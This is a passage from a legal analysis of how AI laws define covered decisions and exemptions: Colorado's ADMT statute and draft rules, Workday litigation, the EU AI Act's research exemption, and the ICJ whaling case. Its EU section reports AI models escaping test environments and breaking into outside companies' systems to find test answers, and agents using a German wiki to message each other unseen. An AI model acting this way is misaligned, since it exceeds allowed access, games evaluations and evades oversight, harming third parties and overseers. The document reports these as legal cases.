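This stretches the word "decision", and a court that went by ordinary meaning might well have sided with SCHUFA, but it is hard to fault as a reading of the article's purpose. Its weak point is "draws strongly", a phrase that the Court took from the German court's question and did not define. Mondaq's *With Reference to the Judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what the phrase means in practice. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score meets the test, but it is unclear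 whether a bank that refuses 60 per cent of them does. The agency's legal position also depends on how its customers behave, which it may not know. It could require lenders by contract to weigh other information too. Its lawyers would cite that clause after a complaint, though it shouldn't help much if the lenders ignored it.

### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024 but never took effect. It covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. The statute defined a substantial factor broadly, as something generated by AI that "assists in making" the decision and is "capable of altering the outcome". Even advice that a manager read and rejected could meet that definition, so arguing that the software only advised would have been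 almost useless as a defence.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", or ADMT, which processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The main duties apply only where the technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This means the output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* discusses a proposal with the same test and calls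 it a higher bar than the old one.

The change from "capable of altering" to "affects" matters because a developer can test before a sale whether a score is capable of altering an outcome, but people learn only afterwards, if at all, whether it affected a particular outcome. Yet the new law requires an employer to notify applicants before using the technology in this way, so the employer has to predict how its managers will use the score. A prominent public notice is enough, and cautious employers will probably post one however they read the definition, though an applicant's lawyer may later call it an admission.

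The parties can also reasonably disagree about how to read the definition's list of ways an output can affect the outcome. The list includes ranking, scoring and recommending, and ends with a catch-all, "otherwise meaningfully altering" the way someone decides. A rejected applicant will argue that scoring is on the list, so a score that someone used affects the outcome. The employer will argue that the last phrase applies to the whole list, so scoring counts only when it meaningfully alters the way someone decides.

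Elsewhere the drafters used a defined term where its definition doesn't fit. The statute defines "materially influence" as something an ADMT output does to a decision, but it also refers to bug fixes that do not "materially influence" a system's performance, where that definition makes no sense. Courts can set the definition aside there because the definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", but a party could use the same phrase to argue that the definition doesn't apply in other provisions.

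A broader exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language. Such technology isn't ADMT if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits using its content in them. Suppose a manager pastes fifty CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and follows its advice. The chatbot's maker will point to its policy. The applicant's best reply is that the exclusion doesn't apply if "a person" intended the technology for such a decision, and that the manager counts as one.

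Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure duties and consumer rights, and the statute creates no new right to sue. The definition will still matter in private lawsuits. In a case under the state's existing discrimination law, a developer is liable only to the extent that its technology materially influenced the decision, and the court divides fault between developer and employer. An employer that gave no notice therefore has reason to tell the attorney general that the score hardly mattered, and to tell the court in a discrimination case that it mattered a great deal. Neither the developer nor the employer can escape liability just by blaming the software, because under the statute using ADMT is no defence to a claim under other law.

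### A lawsuit that never reached the definition

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by making developers build the state's preferred views into their systems. It also challenged the law as vague. That challenge would have been difficult to make against the term "substantial factor", because breadth is a different fault from vagueness, and the definition was so broad that a company could be fairly sure almost any use of AI in hiring counted.

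The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April with a separate claim under the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that the law required developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion" and other characteristics, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). That claim was about what the law required of developers, so a clearer definition of "substantial factor" wouldn't have answered it.

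By then the state had little wish to defend the law as written. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered that there be no penalties or investigations for alleged violations occurring up to fourteen days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI was to file that motion after the attorney general finished writing rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Less than three weeks after the order, the legislature's replacement became law. No court has ruled on whether "substantial factor" was too vague, or on what that term or "materially influence" means.

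*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that the litigation was continuing despite the repeal and that enforcement was still suspended. How far the suspension protects anyone under the new law is open to argument. The order by the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) mentions "any legislation that may replace or amend" the 2024 act, which suggests that the judge expected the suspension to outlast that act. But Bloomberg Government describes a general halt to enforcement, while Jenner & Block describe a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. An employer planning to rely on the halt in January would need to know which description is correct.

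### The attorney general's two tests

Senate Bill 26-189 allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" by rule, including through presumptions and examples. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law put two alternative standards to the public in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Both presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this presumption, and the standards differ in what the employer must show.

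Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A factor is not de minimis merely because others mattered more. The employer can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the manager recorded an independent judgement before the score was available, never saw the score, or applied a documented cut-off such as a minimum grade average.

Standard 2 is easier on employers. It treats a factor as de minimis if it "is not a substantial factor", which may be the case when independent factors played "a significantly larger role". As evidence, the employer can show that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, understood it, and had authority to act on it.

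According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, the department chose Standard 2 for its revised draft of 6 October. As worded in August, that standard brings back "substantial factor", a phrase the legislature had just repealed. The phrase set a low bar in the 2024 law, which nearly everything cleared, but it sets a high one in Standard 2. An applicant's lawyer could argue that Colorado has already defined the phrase and that the old definition should guide the new rule. The argument probably fails, because the legislature repealed that definition, but the drafters could have avoided it by choosing other words.

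Standard 2 may also stray from the statute. Suppose an automated score counts for a quarter of a hiring decision and interviews count for the rest. The interviews play a significantly larger role, so the score may be de minimis under the rule, though few people would call a quarter trifling. The legislature gave the attorney general power to clarify how the definition applies, and a challenger would say that this narrows it instead. (An example in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, is easier. There the score has the same weight as the interviewers' scores, and the employer has to tell the rejected candidate so.)

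Industry groups wanted the rules narrower still. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, asked for a test of "substantial, actual reliance". One indicator would be whether the outcome would plausibly have differed without the output. CCIA (2026), another technology trade group, proposed a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law where a human keeps full authority over the decision. That would write the advice defence into the rules, but people with full authority may still follow the software, as the banks in *SCHUFA* did when they almost never lent to people with low scores, though they were presumably free to do so.

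Crenshaw's objection to the presumption's last element is better. A trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds triggers it, so, in his words, the rule "conflates correlation with causation". This is logically right, but the employer knows how its manager worked and the attorney general doesn't. Without some presumption, the state would have to prove what was in the manager's mind. The main question is what evidence is enough to rebut the presumption. Crenshaw acknowledges that the October draft improved on earlier ones on this point by recognising independent review and consistently applied cut-offs.

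The rules were still proposals at the public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups asked the attorney general to revisit them. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked him to strengthen them. He must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but rules on the term "materially influence" are optional. If he issues none on that term, courts will have to work from the statute alone.

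### Workday and the older law

A federal court in California had already heard the same defence in a case under discrimination statutes that don't mention software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to process applications. Every employer rejected him, one of them at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which answered that it sold tools and that its customers did the hiring.

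In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed. The federal statutes cover an employer's "agent", and she held that Workday could be one if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it their usual job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She contrasted software that recommends and rejects candidates with a spreadsheet or an email program, which carries out a task but has no part in the decision. She was also concerned about a gap like the one in *SCHUFA*. A vendor might deliberately screen out a protected group without its customers' knowledge. The customers would lack the intent to discriminate, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the statutes covered the vendor.

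In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged forty and over. Two months later she included applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. Neither order decided whether the software discriminates. The word "agent" worked well here because it describes a relationship and doesn't mention technology. But applying it depends heavily on evidence, since Mobley still has to prove how much of the screening employers handed over to Workday.

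### One hiring score under each test

In a hypothetical case, an employer buys a tool that scores job applicants out of 100. A manager opens an application, glances at a score of 41 and rejects the applicant, who complains. The manager may have read the CV closely after seeing the score, or she may have looked at little else.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with California's new regulations, which take effect on the same day. California's regulations cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

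| Test | She reads the CV closely | She looks at little else |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | Probably not covered, if managers often depart from the score | Probably covered, if low scorers almost never get through |
| Colorado's 2024 law, had it applied | Covered, because the score could have altered the outcome | Covered |
| Colorado's 2026 law, on its wording alone | Unclear, because the CV may have settled the matter | Covered |
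| Standard 1 | Presumed covered, and hard to rebut because she saw the score first | Covered |
| Standard 2 | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut it | Covered |
| California's regulations | Arguably covered, because she never analysed the score | Covered |
| Federal discrimination law, as in *Mobley* | A weak case that the employer delegated screening to the vendor | A stronger case |

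California's rule gives an odd result for the careful manager. She gave the software little attention and the applicant a lot, which is presumably what the regulators want. But on a literal reading she wasn't involved, because she didn't analyse the output. Her employer would answer that it didn't use the score to make the decision.

Article 22 is the only test in the table that depends mainly on other applicants' results, because *SCHUFA* turned on what lenders did in almost all cases. One manager's afternoon proves little either way. The employer could also try to distinguish *SCHUFA* if it had built the scoring tool itself, since it would then have the information needed to explain the score and the gap that worried the Court wouldn't exist. (The AI Act asks a different question again, because Annex III lists recruitment tools by their intended use.)

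Both versions of the manager leave nearly the same evidence. The log shows that she opened the score and then rejected the applicant, and she will say that she read the CV. The best available evidence may be how long the CV was open on her screen. Standard 1 gives employers a reason to produce better evidence by hiding the score until the manager has recorded her own view. This would be a safeguard if she considered the application first, but a manager with two hundred applications could easily defeat it by typing "not a strong fit" in every box before looking at the scores.

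## The EU research exemption after AI agents broke into outside systems

A company can concede that its software is AI and still escape most of the AI Act by arguing that it was only testing the software. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market. In the summer of 2026, the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The European Commission is now deciding whether to open formal investigations. Its case depends on a few phrases from product law, which normally deals with products that stay in the factory until they are shipped.

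### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test, which measured how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three intrusions, which the company had found by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. The earliest was in April. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

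| Developer | Who was affected | Models involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, and four accounts on four other services | Several, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype |
| Anthropic | A company, including a database with several hundred rows of live data | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Anthropic | Fifteen systems, one of them at a security company | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic | A third company, through one of its online applications | An internal research model |

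For the legal dispute, the most important fact about each model is whether it was already on the EU market when it was tested. OpenAI said that the prototype was for internal research only and "was never intended for public release", and that the company had since deactivated it. OpenAI gave no release date for Sol, and MLex (2026) described the models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased. Anthropic did not say whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were on the market when they were tested. If any of these models was already on the market, its developer would find it much harder to rely on an exemption for work before release.

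Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a test.

### The Commission's inquiry

Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. It can now demand documents, get access to models, require providers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

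By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than thirty AI companies. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Act's Scientific Panel that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Commission had called the panel, an expert group, to a special meeting on loss of control of models.

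The most recent account, from 6 December, is Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. They also said the companies could be charged with failing to assess risks properly during internal research.

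All the intrusions in the table happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The companies can argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that ended before then. The Commission would answer that the duties had applied since August 2025 and that only their enforcement came later. That answer is stronger for a failure to report, which may have continued into August, than for a break-in that ended in July.

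### Article 2(6): research as the sole purpose

Article 2(6) exempts from the Act any AI system or model that a company developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". OpenAI's prototype seems to fit, since the company describes it as a research model it never planned to sell. The article also exempts the output of such a model, so OpenAI could even argue that the prototype's actions inside Hugging Face were output.

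The Commission would focus on the word "sole". OpenAI's business is selling AI, and it presumably uses what it learns from a prototype in later products. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of a legal memorandum by Matteo Pistillo, supports a narrow reading. Recital 25, in the Act's preamble, contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation and its official guidance, which describe scientific research as work done under controlled conditions, on a laboratory scale, and without the aim of developing a product. His examples of AI models that might qualify include a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies, and "model organisms", which researchers study much as biologists study fruit flies. He accepts that the Commission could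 choose a broader definition that covers research on the scale of CERN's particle collider.

The International Court of Justice judged the purpose of Japan's whaling programme by what it was designed to do. If a court takes the same approach to OpenAI's prototype, the company's internal plans, which aren't public, will matter more than how it described the prototype in July.

Anthropic would have more trouble relying on Article 2(6), because its own disclosure describes such tests as "a critical step in developing and releasing models", which is close to a definition of product-oriented research. That may matter little, because Recital 25 also exempts product-oriented research until the product is placed on the market or put into service, and Article 2(8) contains the corresponding rule. The more closely a test is tied to a coming release, the more it fits Article 2(8) rather than Article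 2(6).

### Article 2(8): testing that reached the real world

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it is placed on the market or put into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". His reading seems right for whatever happened inside the closed environments.

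The Commission could first reply that the article exempts the activity of testing, not the model being tested. Breaking into another company's database is a different activity, so the exemption would end where the test environment ends. OpenAI could respond that, by its own account of the incident, the models entered Hugging Face's systems to find solutions to the test problems, so they were still taking the test, even though they were cheating.

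The last sentence of Article 2(8) gives the Commission a second argument, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. MLex notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from an environment meant to contain it. Anthropic may be worse off than OpenAI here, because its models were connected to the internet from the start, while OpenAI's had to break out to reach it. Anthropic's tests therefore arguably took place in real-world conditions, whether or not anybody knew it. Anthropic contrasted the two cases in its own favour, pointing out that its models used an open path and did not break out. This may well make its models' behaviour less alarming, but it helps the Commission argue that the exemption does not apply.

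The company would reply that Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This describes a planned trial, such as a hospital's trial of a diagnostic tool on real patients, and nobody at Anthropic planned to gather data from strangers' servers. The wording favors the company, though a court that gave more weight to the Act's purpose might doubt that the drafters wanted stricter rules for a careful trial than for an accidental one.

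Even if the Commission wins on Article 2(8), it still has to find a duty that the company breached. Without the exemption, the company falls under the Act's ordinary rules, but most of those apply only to someone who has placed a product on the market or put it into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. That is persuasive as a statement of what the law should achieve, but it doesn't show which article would apply.

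### Article 3(63): a prototype that may not count as a model

The duties most relevant to these incidents, in Article 55, apply only to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of tasks it can perform, but excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

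The exception's wording is very favorable to OpenAI. If the exception applies, the most capable model involved in the Hugging Face incident was not legally a general-purpose AI model, no matter how many tasks it could do.

Against this, the Commission can cite Recital 97, which describes the same exception but limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If OpenAI's staff had also used the prototype for everyday work, such as writing software (no public evidence shows that they did), the Commission could argue that the exception no longer covered it. OpenAI would answer that "sole" appears in the recital and not in the article, and that the EU's highest court uses recitals to explain an article's words but not to contradict them. It might add that writing software for the next model is development too.

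The research exemption does not cover tests of a model that was already on the market, because it applies only to research done "before" the model was placed there. If Sol, Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was available in the EU when it was tested, the Commission can base its case on that model without relying on the prototype.

### "Placed on the market" and "put into service"

Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first makes it available on the EU market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. "Putting into service" applies to AI systems, meaning finished applications, and not to the models inside them. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system to its first user, or starts using the system itself in the EU, for its intended purpose.

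The companies read supply as something a provider does deliberately for someone else. On that reading, OpenAI supplied its prototype to no one, and a program that breaks out of a test has no customer. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as put into service, and said the Act's drafters "never envisaged" the problem. The Act's remedies support his view. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which makes sense for a product on sale but would have little effect on one that its developer never released and has already switched off. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is now using another.

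Commission officials have replied with at least two theories. In September the Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that regulators would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 gives the theory some support. It exempts a provider that uses its own model for purely internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. By implication, internal use that is essential to a product may count, and testing seems essential because a developer could hardly sell an advanced model without it.

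Under this theory, the exemption for testing a model before it is placed on the market would cover almost nothing. Developers test every model, so if testing placed a model on the market, each one would be there from its first test. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected for a different reason. He told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

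The second, narrower theory is that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. An unnamed Commission official described it to Euronews in October, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" and giving Hugging Face as an example of an escape that would count. According to Euronews, Hugging Face operates worldwide and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

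That theory fits most people's sense of who should answer for the damage, and it doesn't affect ordinary testing. But it replaces the Act's test, whether the provider supplied the model on the market, with whether the model had effects there. The virus comparison has the same problem, because a laboratory that leaks a virus is at fault for failing in its duty to contain it, not for placing it on the market. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", pointed to a similar problem in the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori questioned whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it.

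### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

Pistillo wrote before any of these incidents became public, and about a different situation. His subject is internal deployment, in which a developer makes a model or system available only to its own staff. Unlike California's frontier AI law, which mentions internal use expressly, the EU Act doesn't settle whether it covers this. He finds four routes by which it could:

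- A developer puts a system into service if it makes the system available for its own use in the EU.
- It may place a system on the market by making it available for business use there, including in its own business.
- Staff in the EU who use an internal system may make the company a "deployer" located in the EU.
- If staff in the EU receive the output of a system that runs abroad, that output is used in the EU.

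A company can object that these routes concern AI systems, and that for general-purpose models the Act mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo again relies on Recital 97, which says a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Developers generally have to connect a model to tools and permissions before their staff can do much with it, so most internal use would involve a system and bring the model within the Act.

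Pistillo's argument is careful and mostly persuasive for a company that lets its engineers work with an unreleased model every day. It is much weaker for the 2026 incidents, because he accepts that everything before deployment, including experiments and training, falls outside the Act under Article 2(8). A test to find out what a model can do looks like part of that earlier stage. The Commission could use his argument only by showing that the model was already in internal use for other work when the test took place, so the test did not come before deployment. It would also need a connection to the EU, which for two American companies could depend on whether somebody in a European office had access to the model.

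Scannell's comments concern development and testing, and Pistillo largely agrees with him on both, so lawyers who disagree with Pistillo don't need to show that he is wrong about internal deployment.

### Article 55 and risks from development

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. This is probably the most useful sentence in the Act for the Commission, because if risks from development count, the drafters can't have meant providers to ignore development until release. Under Recital 115, a provider should also report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", which supports the same reading.

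The Commission relied on this idea in September, when it told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The charge that Bloomberg's sources described, a failure of risk assessment during internal research, depends on the same idea.

OpenAI and Anthropic would reply that Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, and that Article 3(63) excludes a model in development from that class. On their reading, the word "development" still has an effect, because a company that releases a model must have considered the risks that arose while building it, and must continue to do so as it develops the model further. Before release, they would argue, there is no model in the legal sense to assess.

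Unusually for this dispute, both readings give every word a meaning, and which one applies may depend on the model. If a company tested a model before releasing it in the EU, the Commission can argue that the duty, once it applied, also covered the earlier test. The duty might never begin for a prototype that never reaches the market. The Commission could still try to show that the prototype came from the same training run as a model on sale, and that the two are a single model at different stages. If that argument failed, a developer would have fewer duties for a dangerous model it keeps to itself than for a safer one it sells. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk appears "with technological availability" and not when a company offers a model to the public. He added that if the exemption is that broad, the Act needs updating.

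The Commission has also made its own position harder to defend. An anonymous official told a journalist that the Commission won't enforce the rules in the testing phase, which is hard to reconcile with a spokesperson's statement that the duties start with the first large training run. Defence lawyers will quote the official against the spokesperson. The official's remark binds nobody, but it does suggest that even inside the Commission it was not obvious that the duties start that early.

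### A serious incident without any harm

Article 55 also requires providers to report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay". An episode on a German website raises the question of how much harm makes an incident serious. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The agents, which belonged to OpenAI, had used the site for two months in the spring to pass messages to one another. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

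Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, must lead directly or indirectly to at least one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

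The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* observes. Thousands of unwanted posts may count as harm to property, but that harm is hard to call serious when the site was almost abandoned. The Commission's best chance of classifying the episode as a serious incident is the category on fundamental rights, which doesn't contain the word "serious". Even a small breach of data protection law might be enough, for example if the agents had misused personal data, but nobody has reported that they did. On the known facts, the wiki episode was probably not a serious incident.

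OpenAI filed an incident report anyway. The Commission later confirmed receiving it but did not say when OpenAI had sent it, PYMNTS reported. No one has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The Commission could later cite it as a sign that OpenAI thought the incident was serious. OpenAI could answer that it was being cautious. Regulators who want early reports would be unwise to treat a cautious report as an admission that the incident was serious.

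The report is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's silence about another incident. In May its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report of this. The article also notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Herbosch (2026), who sits on the Scientific Panel that advises the AI Office, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

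OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets firmer deadlines than "without undue delay". A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first category has no equivalent in Article 3(49), so a signatory has agreed to report some incidents that the statutory definition may not cover. How a company labels an incident can therefore determine its deadline, or whether it has one. OpenAI handled Hugging Face as a security incident. It classed the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend, and said in a statement quoted by CTech that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* replies that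 OpenAI had signed a standard, but accepts that a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category cleanly. (California's law, by contrast, has a category of incident that requires no injury.)

The code's deadlines run from when a provider becomes aware of an incident. Outside researchers published the story, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. To decide that the report was late, the Commission would have to establish who at OpenAI knew about the wiki and whether what they knew counted as awareness of an incident.

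## Treaty terms decided by judges: scientific whaling and online music

Japan was hunting whales in the Antarctic under a treaty exemption for scientific research. Australia thought the science was a pretext and sued in 2010. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, had to decide whether whaling counts as research just because the government doing it says so.

### Who decides what counts as research

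The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling dates from 1946. In 1982 its members voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew the objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the first season the moratorium bound it. In 2005 it moved on to a larger programme, JARPA II, which Australia challenged.

Article VIII of the convention begins "Notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention" and lets a member government permit its nationals "to kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research". The government can limit the number of whales and set "such other conditions as the Contracting Government thinks fit". Whaling that follows the article is "exempt from the operation of this Convention". The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, and both sides accepted that permit holders could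 sell the meat.

Japan relied on the discretion in "thinks fit". According to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan argued that the government issuing a permit is best placed to assess the research, and that judges could intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, its lawyers accepted a stricter test, whether the decision was "objectively reasonable".

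The Court held that a government may refuse a permit or set its conditions, but that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It first asked whether the programme involved scientific research. It then asked whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, and judged this by whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

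Australia had proposed defining scientific research by a defined question, appropriate methods (killing only where nothing else would work), peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. The Court declined to adopt this definition, saying it largely reflected one expert's view of well-conceived science. It gave no definition of its own but accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific. Cannizzaro (2016) sees two standards in the judgment, a looser one for what counts as research and a stricter one for whether the killing served it (*Proportionality and Margin of Appreciation in the Whaling Case*).

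The Court didn't look for hidden motives either. Governments often have several aims, and an official's wish for whale meat doesn't disqualify a programme. But the research aims alone must justify the number of whales killed. A government can therefore sell the meat to pay for the science, but can't kill extra whales to raise more money.

### The numbers

JARPA II's aims included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling how whale species compete for food. Japan said these new aims explained why it needed about twice as many minke whales as before, and whales from two more species.

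| Species | Yearly target in the old programme's last years | Yearly target in JARPA II | Actual catch in JARPA II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 400, give or take 10% | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | None | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | None | 50 | None |

Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the whaling commission's chair, and its main ship couldn't haul the larger fin whales aboard. It blamed the low minke catch on a fire and on sabotage by activists. The Court found it plausible that sabotage had contributed, but noted that catches had already dropped to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan described. Japan kept the same aims and targets throughout. It told the Court that a smaller catch would still give useful results if the research ran longer or accepted less accuracy,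 which made it harder to see why the target had to be 850.

The way Japan had calculated its targets hurt its case more. The researchers wanted to track, among other things, the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. If that share started at 90 per cent, detecting a 1.5 per cent rate of decline would take 663 whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. Japan chose six years for minke whales and twelve for fin and humpback whales, although it wanted to model all three species together. It gave the Court more than one reason for the six years and withdrew one of them. Its own expert, Lars Walløe, called the period "arbitrary". The plan's calculations also showed that detecting a particular change in the age of sexual maturity would take at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpback whales a year, but Japan had set the target at 50 of each.

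By 2014 the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales and were unrelated to the programme's aims, though the Court accepted that the main results would come later. Japan could not produce any study of whether methods that don't kill whales would have worked. In 2012 the head of its Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

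The Court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. It also found, by thirteen to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for scientific review.

Two of the three bans that Australia relied on mention only "commercial" whaling, but the Court held that they cover all whaling outside the research exemption, except subsistence whaling by aboriginal peoples. Otherwise, no rule would have covered whaling that was neither commercial nor for research. Australia therefore didn't have to prove that JARPA II was commercial.

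### The dissents

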